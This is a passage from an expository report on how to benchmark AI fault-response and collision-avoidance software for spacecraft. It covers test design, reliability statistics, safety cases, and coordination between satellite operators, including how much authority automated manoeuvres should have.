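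The AI should run on a flight computer or an equally limited one, because a correct answer can arrive too late on slow hardware. Mei and colleagues allow half a second per decision, and in some questions the evidence expires during that time. Their model usually took 0.09 seconds on a desktop computer, so it would miss the deadline on a computer six times slower. Hobbs and colleagues already connect flight processors to simulators. *Empirical Evaluation of Diagnostic Algorithm Performance Using a Generic Framework* (Feldman, Kurtoglu and colleagues, 2010) scored fault-diagnosis software on its processor time and memory use as well as its answers.

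Every benchmark also needs a simple conventional baseline. Mei and colleagues' explicit rules score 100% on their questions, so the 85.3% is no reason to replace them with a neural network. However, the comparison favours the rules because they also define the correct answers. A second baseline should do nothing. In *OperAItor*, 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a plant shutdown if no AI intervenes, so an AI could avoid a shutdown in the other two by doing nothing. Yuan and colleagues required a do-nothing program to score zero on every task and a reference program to complete each one safely.

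Repeated runs are necessary because a system can succeed once by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful model in the cockpit tests, completed 72.6% of its runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency on each task with a simple formula, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed:

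consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Ten successes in ten runs give a consistency of 1, nine give 0.64 and five give 0. Ten failures also give 1, so the figure is useful only alongside the success rate. The benchmark would also have to vary the sensor noise and starting conditions between runs, because a neural network with fixed weights would otherwise usually produce identical runs.

Developers should not see the final test scenarios. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme that applies this principle to AI in general. It keeps the test data in a sealed environment, so that they cannot leak into training, and scores all entrants the same way (NIST, 2026). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks, which come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. A space benchmark would need a similarly trusted host.

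### Why safety needs its own score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

Yuan and colleagues count a run as a success only if the model finishes the task without ever breaking a safety limit. This rule is sensible, but a benchmark still needs a separate safety score. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first for success but broke safety limits in 2.7% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for second-ranked Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is about six runs and one run out of 219, too few to establish which model is safer. Across all 12 models, 276 of the 296 unsafe runs also failed to complete the task, and the success rate treats those runs the same as harmless failures.

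### An invented example: responding to faults in orbit

Suppose an operator wants AI to handle faults on a satellite that takes infrared images day and night and may go six hours without contact with Earth. The AI can turn equipment off, switch to backup units or put the satellite into safe mode, which stops imaging. The satellite must keep its battery above 30%, turn no faster than 2 degrees per second and leave at least one radio receiver on.

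| Conditions | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 40 | A planned turn makes the wheel speeds jump |
| One fault | 30 | A heater sticks on |
| Two faults | 20 | A heater sticks on and the battery reading freezes |
| Fault types withheld from developers | 10 | A software update swaps two temperature readings |

In the two-fault example, the satellite enters Earth's shadow for 35 minutes with 160 watt-hours in a 200-watt-hour battery. It can use 100 watt-hours before it reaches the 30% limit. At its normal draw of 120 watts, it would use 70 watt-hours in the shadow. The stuck heater adds 80 watts, so the satellite would reach the limit after 30 minutes.

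The frozen reading still shows a charge of 80%, so the AI has to detect the extra current instead. If it cuts power to the heater, the satellite can keep taking images. Switching off the 50-watt camera would also keep the battery above its limit until sunrise, but the satellite would stop taking images. The benchmark should score both responses as safe and give the first more credit for continuing the mission.

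Testers run each scenario ten times, making 1,000 runs. To pass, a system must meet four conditions:

- It never breaks a safety limit.
- It delivers at least 10 percentage points more of the planned images than conventional rules do.
- It enters safe mode needlessly in at most 8 of the 400 normal runs.
- It makes every decision within one second on the flight computer.

The average score below gives equal weight to the share of planned images delivered and the share of runs that stay within the safety limits.

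| System | Planned images delivered | Runs that broke a safety limit | Needless safe modes | Slowest decision | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system A | 94% | 18 | 2 | 0.6 s | 96.1 | Fail |
| AI system B | 82% | 0 | 6 | 0.8 s | 91.0 | Pass |
| Conventional rules | 70% | 0 | 4 | 0.01 s | 85.0 | Baseline |
| No response | 55% | 480 | 0 | Not applicable | 53.5 | Baseline |

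System A has the highest average score, even though it broke a safety limit 18 times and system B never did. Safety would have to make up more than 87% of the score before B overtook A, so a separate pass mark for safety is a better solution than changing the weights.

Suppose A failed all ten runs of one fault scenario and one of ten runs in each of eight others. If testers had run each scenario only once, they would have had a 43% chance of seeing none of the eight occasional failures.

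### How far the numbers generalise

NIST's February 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (summarised in its *New Report*), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because a different selection of questions could have produced a different score.

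System A broke a limit in 18 of 600 fault runs, or 3%, with ten runs for each of 60 scenarios. Treating every run as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. But ten runs of one scenario are less informative about other faults than runs of ten different scenarios. A simple method that NIST considers valid for generalised accuracy is to average the runs within each scenario, then calculate the uncertainty from the 60 averages. This increases the margin to about 3.3 points. Both margins are rough because there were so few failures.

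B had no failures in the 60 fault scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, B's failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

NIST also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each system. They need more assumptions but can give more precise results, and can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, but were more consistent on one set when questions were repeated. For system A, this analysis would distinguish the scenario which it always fails, which engineers might be able to fix, from its scattered failures, which may have no single cause.

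NIST demonstrated these methods on 22 language models and three sets of questions, so applying them to spacecraft is an inference. The bigger difficulty is that engineers choose fault scenarios they can imagine, which are not a random sample of what happens in orbit. Even a careful margin of error therefore applies only to faults like the ones tested. To estimate how often the satellite would break a limit in service, engineers would also need to know how often each fault occurs.

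### Using a result in a safety case

An engineer could use system B's result as evidence for the narrow claim that the fault-response software keeps this satellite within its three safety limits under the tested conditions. The safety case would record the operational domain and the versions of the software, simulator and benchmark as context. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends attaching incident rates to a versioned measurement specification, because the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the scoring method can change which agent ranks first.

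The claim would also assume that the simulator behaves like the satellite. A reviewer looking for defeaters might ask what happens as the battery ages. If the battery's capacity fell from 200 to 150 watt-hours and it again entered the shadow 80% full, the satellite could use only 75 watt-hours, instead of 100, before reaching the 30% limit. If the AI took 20 minutes to cut power to the stuck heater, the satellite would use about 97 watt-hours by sunrise, which would take the older battery below the limit but not the new one. The engineer would have to test the older battery too or limit the claim to the first years of the mission.

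NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft from January 2026, begins an evaluation with defining the objective and choosing suitable benchmarks. For a safety case, this means starting with the claim and then finding a benchmark that tests it. NIST also warns that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. For instance, the satellite example has no human controllers, so it could not support a claim that people would notice and correct the AI's mistakes.

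### The case against one common benchmark

One objection is that missions differ too much for a shared benchmark. Entering safe mode may be a good response for a satellite alone in its orbit but dangerous a few metres from another spacecraft. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the right measures of performance depend on who will use a system and for what. A benchmark that averaged results across an orbiting satellite, a lander and a docking craft would have to weight each mission's results, and no single operator would have reason to accept those weights.

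Another objection is that developers will train to the test, especially if contracts depend on the score. Hiding the scenarios helps, but a model can still learn the pattern behind them. Mei and colleagues' test questions were new to their model but came from the same templates as the training questions. That probably explains much of the fall in accuracy when the wording changed. Developers who can submit a system repeatedly can also learn from the scores. Organisers could limit the number of attempts and retire old scenarios, but this would cost more and make results from different years harder to compare.

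The most serious problem is that a shared simulator's errors would affect every entrant. InnoCube's simulator, for instance, left out the delays in its reaction wheels. If a shared simulator had the same omission, every entrant could score well and then perform poorly in orbit, and comparing their scores would not reveal the mistake. Mei and colleagues wrote their decision rules in two separate programs and required both to agree on every answer. This catches programming errors, but any mistake in the rules would appear in both programs. A second simulator built by a different team and comparisons with flight data would provide better protection.

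But separate benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *OrbitZoo* notes that custom-built simulators often use simplified models and take a long time to develop and validate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *SpaceGym* describes research groups across the US Department of Defense building their own tools for the same problems because they have no common ones.

### A common format with different scenarios

Space agencies and companies could instead agree on a common format and let each mission supply its own scenarios. The format would specify how to describe a fault, exchange telemetry and commands, count safety violations and report repeated runs. Each mission would add its spacecraft model, safety limits and pass marks.

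Feldman and colleagues showed in 2010 that part of this is practical. They used one format to describe 14 digital circuits and a NASA test system that imitated a spacecraft's electrical power supply, and used it to compare 13 diagnostic programs. Their benchmark would need substantial changes for autonomous spacecraft, because it played back recorded data, so a program's answer could not affect the next reading. It also covered only sudden faults and treated false alarms and missed faults as equally serious. They admit that any way of describing a system favours some diagnostic methods over others.

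NIST (2026) takes a similar approach in TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework from August for testing many kinds of AI. It is meant to be adaptable because requirements and test methods vary so much between applications.

A common format would answer the objection that missions differ, and it would suit safety cases, each of which concerns a particular system in a particular environment. It would not produce a single ranking, because a perfect score on one mission's scenarios might be easier to achieve than a mediocre score on another's. Mission teams could write easy tests for themselves, so an independent organisation should add hidden scenarios and check the simulator. That organisation would still need realistic fault data, which companies are often reluctant to share.

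## How much experience does a reliability figure need?

A benchmark shows how often a system failed in scenarios that the benchmark's designers chose. Operators may also want a figure for real service, such as less than one failure in 10,000 uses. The amount of experience needed to support such a figure grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a docking system has completed *n* approaches without a failure. If its chance of failing is *p* each time, and the approaches are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance only 5%:

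(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 approaches without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, this means that if the rate were higher, a record with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. That is different from a 95% chance that the rate is lower.

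| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean experience needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses | The reliability that US launch rules require of some flight safety systems |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses | About five years of Perseverance's planner, at 16 runs a day |
| At most 1 failure in a million hours | 3 million hours | 12.5 days for 10,000 satellites |
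| At most 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 34 years for 10,000 satellites |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 uses instead of 30,000.

### The classic limits

Two papers from 1993 showed that safety targets had become far stricter than testing could verify. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

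One way to estimate reliability is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the gains tend to shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this method to test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so fixing later ones improves reliability less.

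Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what clean running predicts. For someone with no prior opinion about the software, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* after a clean period *t*₀ is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that runs for a one-year test without failing would therefore have only a 1 in 11 chance of completing a ten-year mission without failing. That estimate is pessimistic for software with a good pedigree, but a higher one needs evidence other than the test.

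Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. If a simulated run of Perseverance's planner took one minute, a single computer could complete 30,000 runs in three weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at the debate and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. But they warn that when so many tests can be run, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is trustworthy and recognises every failure. If a simulator leaves out a hardware fault, as InnoCube's did, even a million runs would not show how a controller copes with that fault.

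### Why space records rarely fit the formula

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials of an unchanged system in the conditions it will meet in service. Satellites in a constellation usually share software, so they share its errors. If 10,000 of them pass through the same solar storm, their experience may be closer to one trial than to 10,000.

More tests without failures can even reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. They calculate the lowest confidence in the 10,000 figure that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. If the assessor suspects even slightly that successes tend to come in runs, this confidence rises at first but eventually falls, because a very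 long record without failures becomes evidence that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. Confidence does not fall in this way if the software might be free of faults, but Salako and Zhao consider that possibility unrealistic for systems that rely on machine learning.

Software updates also limit how much experience a reliability figure can draw on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) restricts its results to the period between significant software updates, such as further training. If an operator of 10,000 satellites installed new software every month, each version would accumulate about 7.3 million hours. A month without failures would support a bound of about 4 failures per 10 million hours, 400 times weaker than one per billion hours. Engineers can carry over older evidence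 if they can show that an update made nothing worse, but this is difficult for a retrained network because every weight may have changed.

Rare conditions can also cause most of the risk. Suppose a docking camera meets blinding glare in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, and the network always fails when it does. There is a 74% chance that the first 300 approaches include no glare. The network would then have a perfect record without having been tested in the condition that makes it fail.

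### Eight misses in 1,000

A statistical interval cannot correct a badly chosen count. The wildfire detector's 8 misses in 1,000 image tiles give an exact 95% interval of about 0.35% to 1.6% for the miss rate. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of 8 or more misses would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of 8 or fewer would be 2.5%.

This interval accounts only for random variation in which tiles entered the test, not the label errors, the later failures in cities or the tiles without fires. If only 160 tiles had contained fires, the interval for missed fires would be about 2% to 10%.

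### What 207,152 manoeuvres can show

SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that its Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. A satellite moves when the estimated probability of collision is above 3 in 10 million, and SpaceX also applies criteria based on how closely the objects will pass.

Suppose every one of those encounters had stood exactly at the threshold and the satellites had done nothing. The expected number of collisions would have been:

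207,152 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.06

With the avoidance system switched off, the chance of no collision in six months would have been about 94%, almost as high as with the system working perfectly. Six months without a collision would therefore be weak evidence of how well the system works.

The 3/*n* rule leads to the same conclusion. Zero collisions in 207,152 encounters would show only that the risk was below about 1 in 69,000 per encounter, a limit 48 times the risk of doing nothing in this example. Showing that the system did better than doing nothing would take about 10 million encounters without a collision, or 24 years at the same pace.

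The result depends heavily on the real probabilities, which vary between encounters. Many were probably above the threshold, though the distance criteria may have triggered some manoeuvres below it. If the average had been 1 in 100,000, about two collisions would have been expected without any manoeuvres, and the chance of having none would have been only 13%. A clean record would then be reasonable evidence that the system worked. Operators could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the estimated probability for each encounter.

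Even then, the calculation would rest on estimates. Oktenli (2026) stresses in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that a collision probability depends on the model, the tracking data and assumptions about the objects' size. Encounters are also not fully independent trials, because a manoeuvre changes later ones.

### Starting with evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods combine test results with what assessors had good reason to believe beforehand. In ordinary Bayesian analysis, assessors must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and they can rarely justify these probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, they need to state only a partial belief, such as "80% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000". The method uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits this belief.

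In Salako and Zhao's example, the worst case is that the software fails either once in 100,000 uses, just meeting the developers' goal, or once in 10,000, just missing the required standard. Each clean test makes the better possibility more likely. If the tests are independent, the number needed depends strongly on the starting belief:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 |
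|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could make the testing needed for a self-driving car feasible, but that confidence also needs evidence. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, a development method that has succeeded in all of *n* projects has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding in the next. Eight successes would therefore justify the 90% in the table. However, showing by testing alone that each of those eight systems failed at most once in 100,000 uses would have taken 300,000 failure-free trials per system.

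A failure can undo much of this confidence. In one of Salako and Muhammad's 2026 examples, a car's safety monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who considers whether the failure was a missed danger or a false alarm may need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed would ask for about a thousandth as many. The assessor with less information thus reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both use conservative methods. A spacecraft's monitor should therefore log needless aborts and missed dangers separately.

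The owner of a single probe may care more about whether this mission will succeed than about a long-run failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure in future, which is closer to what that owner needs.

### Weighting tests by expected use

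A network's accuracy on a test set predicts its accuracy in service only if the test resembles service. Suppose a docking network misreads 0.1% of images in soft light and 5% in harsh light. If harsh light makes up 5% of the images in orbit, the overall error rate is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

A test set with only 1% harsh images would give a rate of about 0.15%, less than half the true rate. Engineers can test in harsh light as much as they like, as long as they weight the results by how often it will occur.

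In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues developed a method of this kind for image classifiers. It combines the probability that an input will fall in a given region with the classifier's robustness to small changes in inputs there. This works because images of different things usually differ by much more than the small changes used in robustness tests, so all the images in a small region should have the same correct answer. The researchers tried the method on standard datasets and a simulated underwater vehicle.

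For spacecraft, the weights are the least reliable part of the calculation. Nobody knows before launch exactly how often a tumbling satellite will reflect sunlight into the camera, and images can vary in far more ways than any team can sample. Engineers can repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of weights and check whether the claim still holds.

### Learning from near misses

Collisions are too rare to show quickly whether operations are becoming more dangerous, but near misses are common. Over six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). If that number doubled while traffic stayed the same, operators would have a warning long before a collision.

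Turning near misses into a collision rate is harder because it requires knowing what share of such encounters would end in a collision. The number of near misses counted also depends on what operators choose to record and share.

### Multiplying two modest figures

Testing a network and an independent safeguard separately can support a stronger reliability claim than testing the network alone. Suppose a docking network requests no dangerous command in 3,000 simulated approaches. Such a network would rarely trigger its safeguard, so engineers test the safeguard by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults such as false readings or bad commands. If the safeguard blocks all of 3,000 varied dangerous commands, the network and the safeguard each have an upper bound on their failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in one approach is at most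 about one in a million. Showing that directly would take three million approaches without a failure.

Independence between versions is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have. They also show how easily engineers could miss such joint failures. Suppose three versions vote on each answer, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate about 3 joint failures in 100 million hours, when the true number would be about 1,000.

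The same danger applies to a network and its safeguard if they share a sensor, as DART's navigation and collision avoidance did. Injecting faults into the shared parts tests for this more directly than waiting for both to fail together.

### What space reliability standards ask for

The ECSS (2017) dependability standard requires space projects to identify technical risks and use analysis and design methods that ensure they meet their dependability targets. iTeh Standards' *Space product assurance* lists reliability prediction among these methods, along with common-cause analysis, which looks for single events that could disable several parts. Projects must also plan how to demonstrate reliability and monitor performance. BSI's *Space projects programme management dependability assurance requirements*, an international standard, explicitly covers functions implemented in software.

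These requirements, especially common-cause analysis, are useful for AI, but the usual way of predicting reliability does not work well for it. Engineers can estimate how often a radio will fail from the failure rates of its parts. A neural network's mistakes come from its design and training, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that conventional hardware assessments ignore design faults. ECSS's *Q-30* (2021), a training course on the standard, names three pillars of reliability: buying good parts, robust requirements and design, and thorough verification and validation. Good parts make the computer that runs a network more reliable, but they cannot correct mistakes that come from the network's training.

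Other industries have faced the same gap. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, went further and did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A space standard could set a similar limit for learned components, and a project with a stricter target would then need independent safeguards to make up the difference.

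## What must operators agree on when satellites avoid collisions automatically?

Two satellites with reliable avoidance systems can still collide if each moves without knowing the other's plan. Tests of either system alone do not cover this danger, so operators have to agree on what data to exchange and which satellite moves.

### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

Avoiding a collision usually takes six steps:

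1. **Tracking.** Radars and other sensors measure where objects are. Many operators also publish an ephemeris, which is a file of a satellite's predicted positions, and a covariance, which describes how uncertain those positions are.
2. **Screening.** A screening service compares the predicted paths and looks for close approaches. A US military unit, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, screens the files that operators upload to a shared site called Space-Track. Its screening cycle is eight hours.
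3. **Warning.** The operators receive a conjunction data message, which describes the predicted encounter.
4. **Risk assessment.** Software or analysts estimate the probability of collision.
5. **Decision.** The operator chooses whether to move, and how.
6. **Manoeuvre.** The satellite fires its thrusters, and the operator should publish the new path for the next screening.

Operators differ in how much of this sequence they automate. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites made over 1,000 "automated" avoidance manoeuvres a day in 2025, according to a company prospectus quoted in Privett's *Musk’s SpaceX applies to launch 1m satellites into orbit*. SpaceX's reports to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses its satellites, imply closer to 800 a day over almost the same period, so SpaceX may count manoeuvres differently in the two sources. At ESA, several teams typically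 start preparing a manoeuvre when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, although ESA also has a prototype that automates the whole sequence.

None of this requires machine learning. Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million and its distance criteria are fixed rules. A learned component could help predict orbits, or it could choose the manoeuvre, as in the reinforcement-learning research on avoiding debris. A learned planner would make coordination harder, because other operators could not work out from a published rule which way the satellite would go. Its operator would therefore have to announce every planned manoeuvre in time for others to respond.

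### The scale of automatic avoidance

Starlink manoeuvres have quadrupled in eighteen months, according to figures in Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* and SpaceX's latest report.

| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
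| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

A second-generation Starlink satellite now makes about 46 of these manoeuvres a year, or one every eight days. A stricter threshold produces more manoeuvres in the same traffic, and SpaceX describes its present threshold as "even more conservative", so the increase does not measure how much more dangerous orbits have become. The counts alone also do not show how many collisions the manoeuvres prevented.

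A few satellites cause a disproportionate share of avoidance manoeuvres. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times in six months, about ten times a day, to avoid one satellite called Tiantie Keji. The ten satellites that SpaceX lists as the most frequent causes account for about one manoeuvre in fifteen.

The number of manoeuvres could grow much further. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved Starmind, a SpaceX network of up to a million satellites that would process data in orbit. That is about 90 times the roughly 11,000 satellites SpaceX has in orbit now, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). If all million satellites manoeuvred as often as a second-generation Starlink satellite, they would make about 126,000 manoeuvres a day. The real rate could be very different, because it depends on the orbits, the other traffic and the threshold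 for manoeuvring.

The approval also comes with conditions. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040 to keep the whole authorisation. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for two altitude bands below 600 kilometres. For four higher bands, SpaceX must submit a final plan before it launches anything there. A dead satellite cannot avoid a collision, and one in a high orbit may stay there for a very long time. SpaceX must also report twice a year how often it acted on a close approach.

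### How two sensible manoeuvres can cancel out

Suppose satellites A and B belong to different fleets, and both operators receive a warning that A will pass 50 metres below B. A collision would happen if their centres came within 5 metres of each other. The uncertainty in their relative position is 100 metres, meaning one standard deviation in each direction across the encounter. For small objects, the probability of collision is approximately:

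*P* ≈ *R*² ÷ (2*σ*²) × e^(−*d*² ÷ 2*σ*²)

Here *R* is the 5-metre collision distance, *σ* is the uncertainty and *d* is the predicted miss distance. The collision probability is about 1.1 in 1,000, so both operators have good reason to act. Each operator's software plans to raise its own satellite by 500 metres, assuming that the other satellite will stay on its published path.

| What happens | Predicted position of A | Probability of collision |
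|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 50 m below B | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| Only A rises | 450 m above B | 5 in 100 million |
| Only B rises | 550 m below B | 3 in 10 billion |
| Both rise | 50 m below B | 1.1 in 1,000 |

If both satellites rise, they use fuel and end up in the same danger as before, while each operator believes the risk has almost disappeared. If the operators then publish their new paths and screen them again, both systems may raise their satellites again. A's new path could also bring it close to a third satellite, whose operator had screened only A's old path.

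Oktenli warns that one fleet's manoeuvres could invalidate another's forecasts and prompt more manoeuvres, but does not consider a cascade inevitable. ESA's work on automated avoidance emphasises telling others precisely what a satellite intends to do, because separate safety systems can interfere with one another.

Engineers could test for this problem by connecting two operators' systems to the same closed-loop simulation and delaying some of the messages between them. A simulation in which the other satellite never reacts would not reveal the problem, and both systems could get a perfect score.

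### Would a common threshold help?

The simplest agreement would be a single collision probability at which every satellite has to move. Operators could predict when their neighbours would act, and a regulator could check whether they had. Cautious operators would also no longer do most of the manoeuvring. SpaceX's threshold is more than 300 times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that it cites as the industry standard, and other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in six months, excluding moves made under special agreements.

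However, a common threshold could make it more common for both satellites in an encounter to move. When the probability of collision is between 3 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, a Starlink satellite now moves, while an operator that follows the industry standard leaves its satellite where it is. This difference works as a crude rule for which satellite moves. If every operator adopted Starlink's threshold, both satellites would try to move in all of these encounters.

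The estimated probability also depends on how good the data are, and worse data can lower it without making the satellites any safer. If the uncertainty about the positions of A and B were 1 kilometre instead of 100 metres, the estimate would fall from 1.1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 100,000. At 10 kilometres it would be 1.2 in 10 million, below even Starlink's threshold.

Understating uncertainty is also dangerous. SpaceX complains that some operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties and others publish physically impossible paths. Suppose two satellites are due to pass 450 metres apart, and their operators give an uncertainty of 100 metres when the true value is 300. Software would calculate a collision probability of 5 in 100 million and do nothing. The correct probability would be about 4.5 in 100,000, which is 900 times higher.

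Even with good data, the same collision probability can justify different decisions. Oktenli's examples include encounters in which the other spacecraft is crewed, the other satellite can also move, or a satellite has little fuel left. A common threshold would be more useful for setting when operators must contact each other than when a satellite must move.

### Agreeing who moves

Oktenli argues that operators need common messages and coordination rules instead of one global threshold. They should be able to tell whether a message contains an observation, an estimate or a non-binding recommendation. An alert should include the data's age, the model version and the source of the uncertainty figures. Operators should also know who has accepted responsibility for moving, and when that responsibility starts and ends.

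SpaceX already divides responsibility by time when another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving well before the encounter, and SpaceX takes over closer to it. Suppose B is the visitor and the handover is 12 hours before the closest approach. B can move until then. After that, it must stay on its published path while A makes any further correction. If B's thrusters fail, A can still get out of the way. The two operators also don't need to contact each other about every manoeuvre.

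The handover has to leave time for another screening. If B moved at the last permitted moment and its operator published the new path just after a screening had begun, the next one might not begin for almost eight hours, leaving A about four hours to respond. If the handover came six hours before the encounter, A might get no new warning.

SpaceX's experience is evidence that such agreements are practical, but weak evidence of how often they fail. The company coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026, but says it is difficult to count the manoeuvres that the other satellites made under these agreements.

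Many operators do not share enough data for such an agreement. SpaceX reports that some publish no ephemerides for long periods or announce manoeuvres too late for screening, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. New satellites are a particular problem because the squadron can take between one day and several weeks after launch to catalogue and screen them. SpaceX reduces this risk by releasing its satellites at about 300 kilometres, where few other spacecraft operate, and by arranging temporary catalogue numbers in advance. The Hoover Institution's *Space Safety and Sustainability, Part II* recommends that the United States adopt clear domestic policies on sharing data.

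When SpaceX cannot reach the other operator in a high-risk encounter, it moves its own satellite. This is sensible as long as only one of the two operators does it. If both did, both satellites would move whenever communication failed, so operators also have to agree on what each will do when they cannot reach each other.

### What the software may do alone

Oktenli divides automated avoidance into three layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be and how uncertain those positions are. The decision layer compares the possible responses and their drawbacks. The authority layer determines which manoeuvres the software may start by itself, and who can veto them or withdraw that permission. If software moves a satellite whenever the collision probability exceeds a threshold, whoever set the threshold has also decided, perhaps without realising it, how much authority the software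 has.

Oktenli would let software make small, reversible adjustments within limits that people approved in advance. The software would need stronger evidence, coordination or fresh human approval for large orbit changes, manoeuvres that seriously interrupt the mission and encounters in which the other side's intentions are unclear. If a satellite has a learned planner, conventional software should enforce these limits, for the same reasons as in other forms of runtime assurance.

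The software should also have less authority when the data are old, models give conflicting results or operators lose contact with each other. The example of A and B supports this, because with an uncertainty of 10 kilometres, raising A by 500 metres would reduce the probability of collision by only about 0.1%. Measuring the satellites' positions again would be far more useful, and Oktenli would still allow the software to request a new measurement.

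Oktenli accepts that waiting for a person to approve a burn can also be dangerous. A satellite that circles Earth every 95 minutes needs about 48 minutes after a small burn to rise by the full 500 metres. If approval came only 20 minutes before the encounter, the same burn would raise A by only about 190 metres. Counting only the change in height, the probability of collision would be about 5 in 10,000, compared with 5 in 100 million after an earlier burn.

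Having a person approve every Starlink manoeuvre would take fairly few staff today. If each approval took ten minutes, SpaceX would need about 24 people working eight-hour shifts every day, but about 2,600 at the manoeuvre rate assumed for Starmind. People who approve hundreds of routine manoeuvres a week may also stop examining them carefully, as controllers may with a telemetry monitor.

The hardest case is a late warning based on poor data, when there is no time to ask anyone and little reason to trust the software's choice. Oktenli would let the software carry out only the safest response that people have already authorised for such conditions. Two operators would have to choose those responses together, because if each independently authorised its satellite to rise, A and B would again cancel out each other's manoeuvres.

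### What the US traffic service provides

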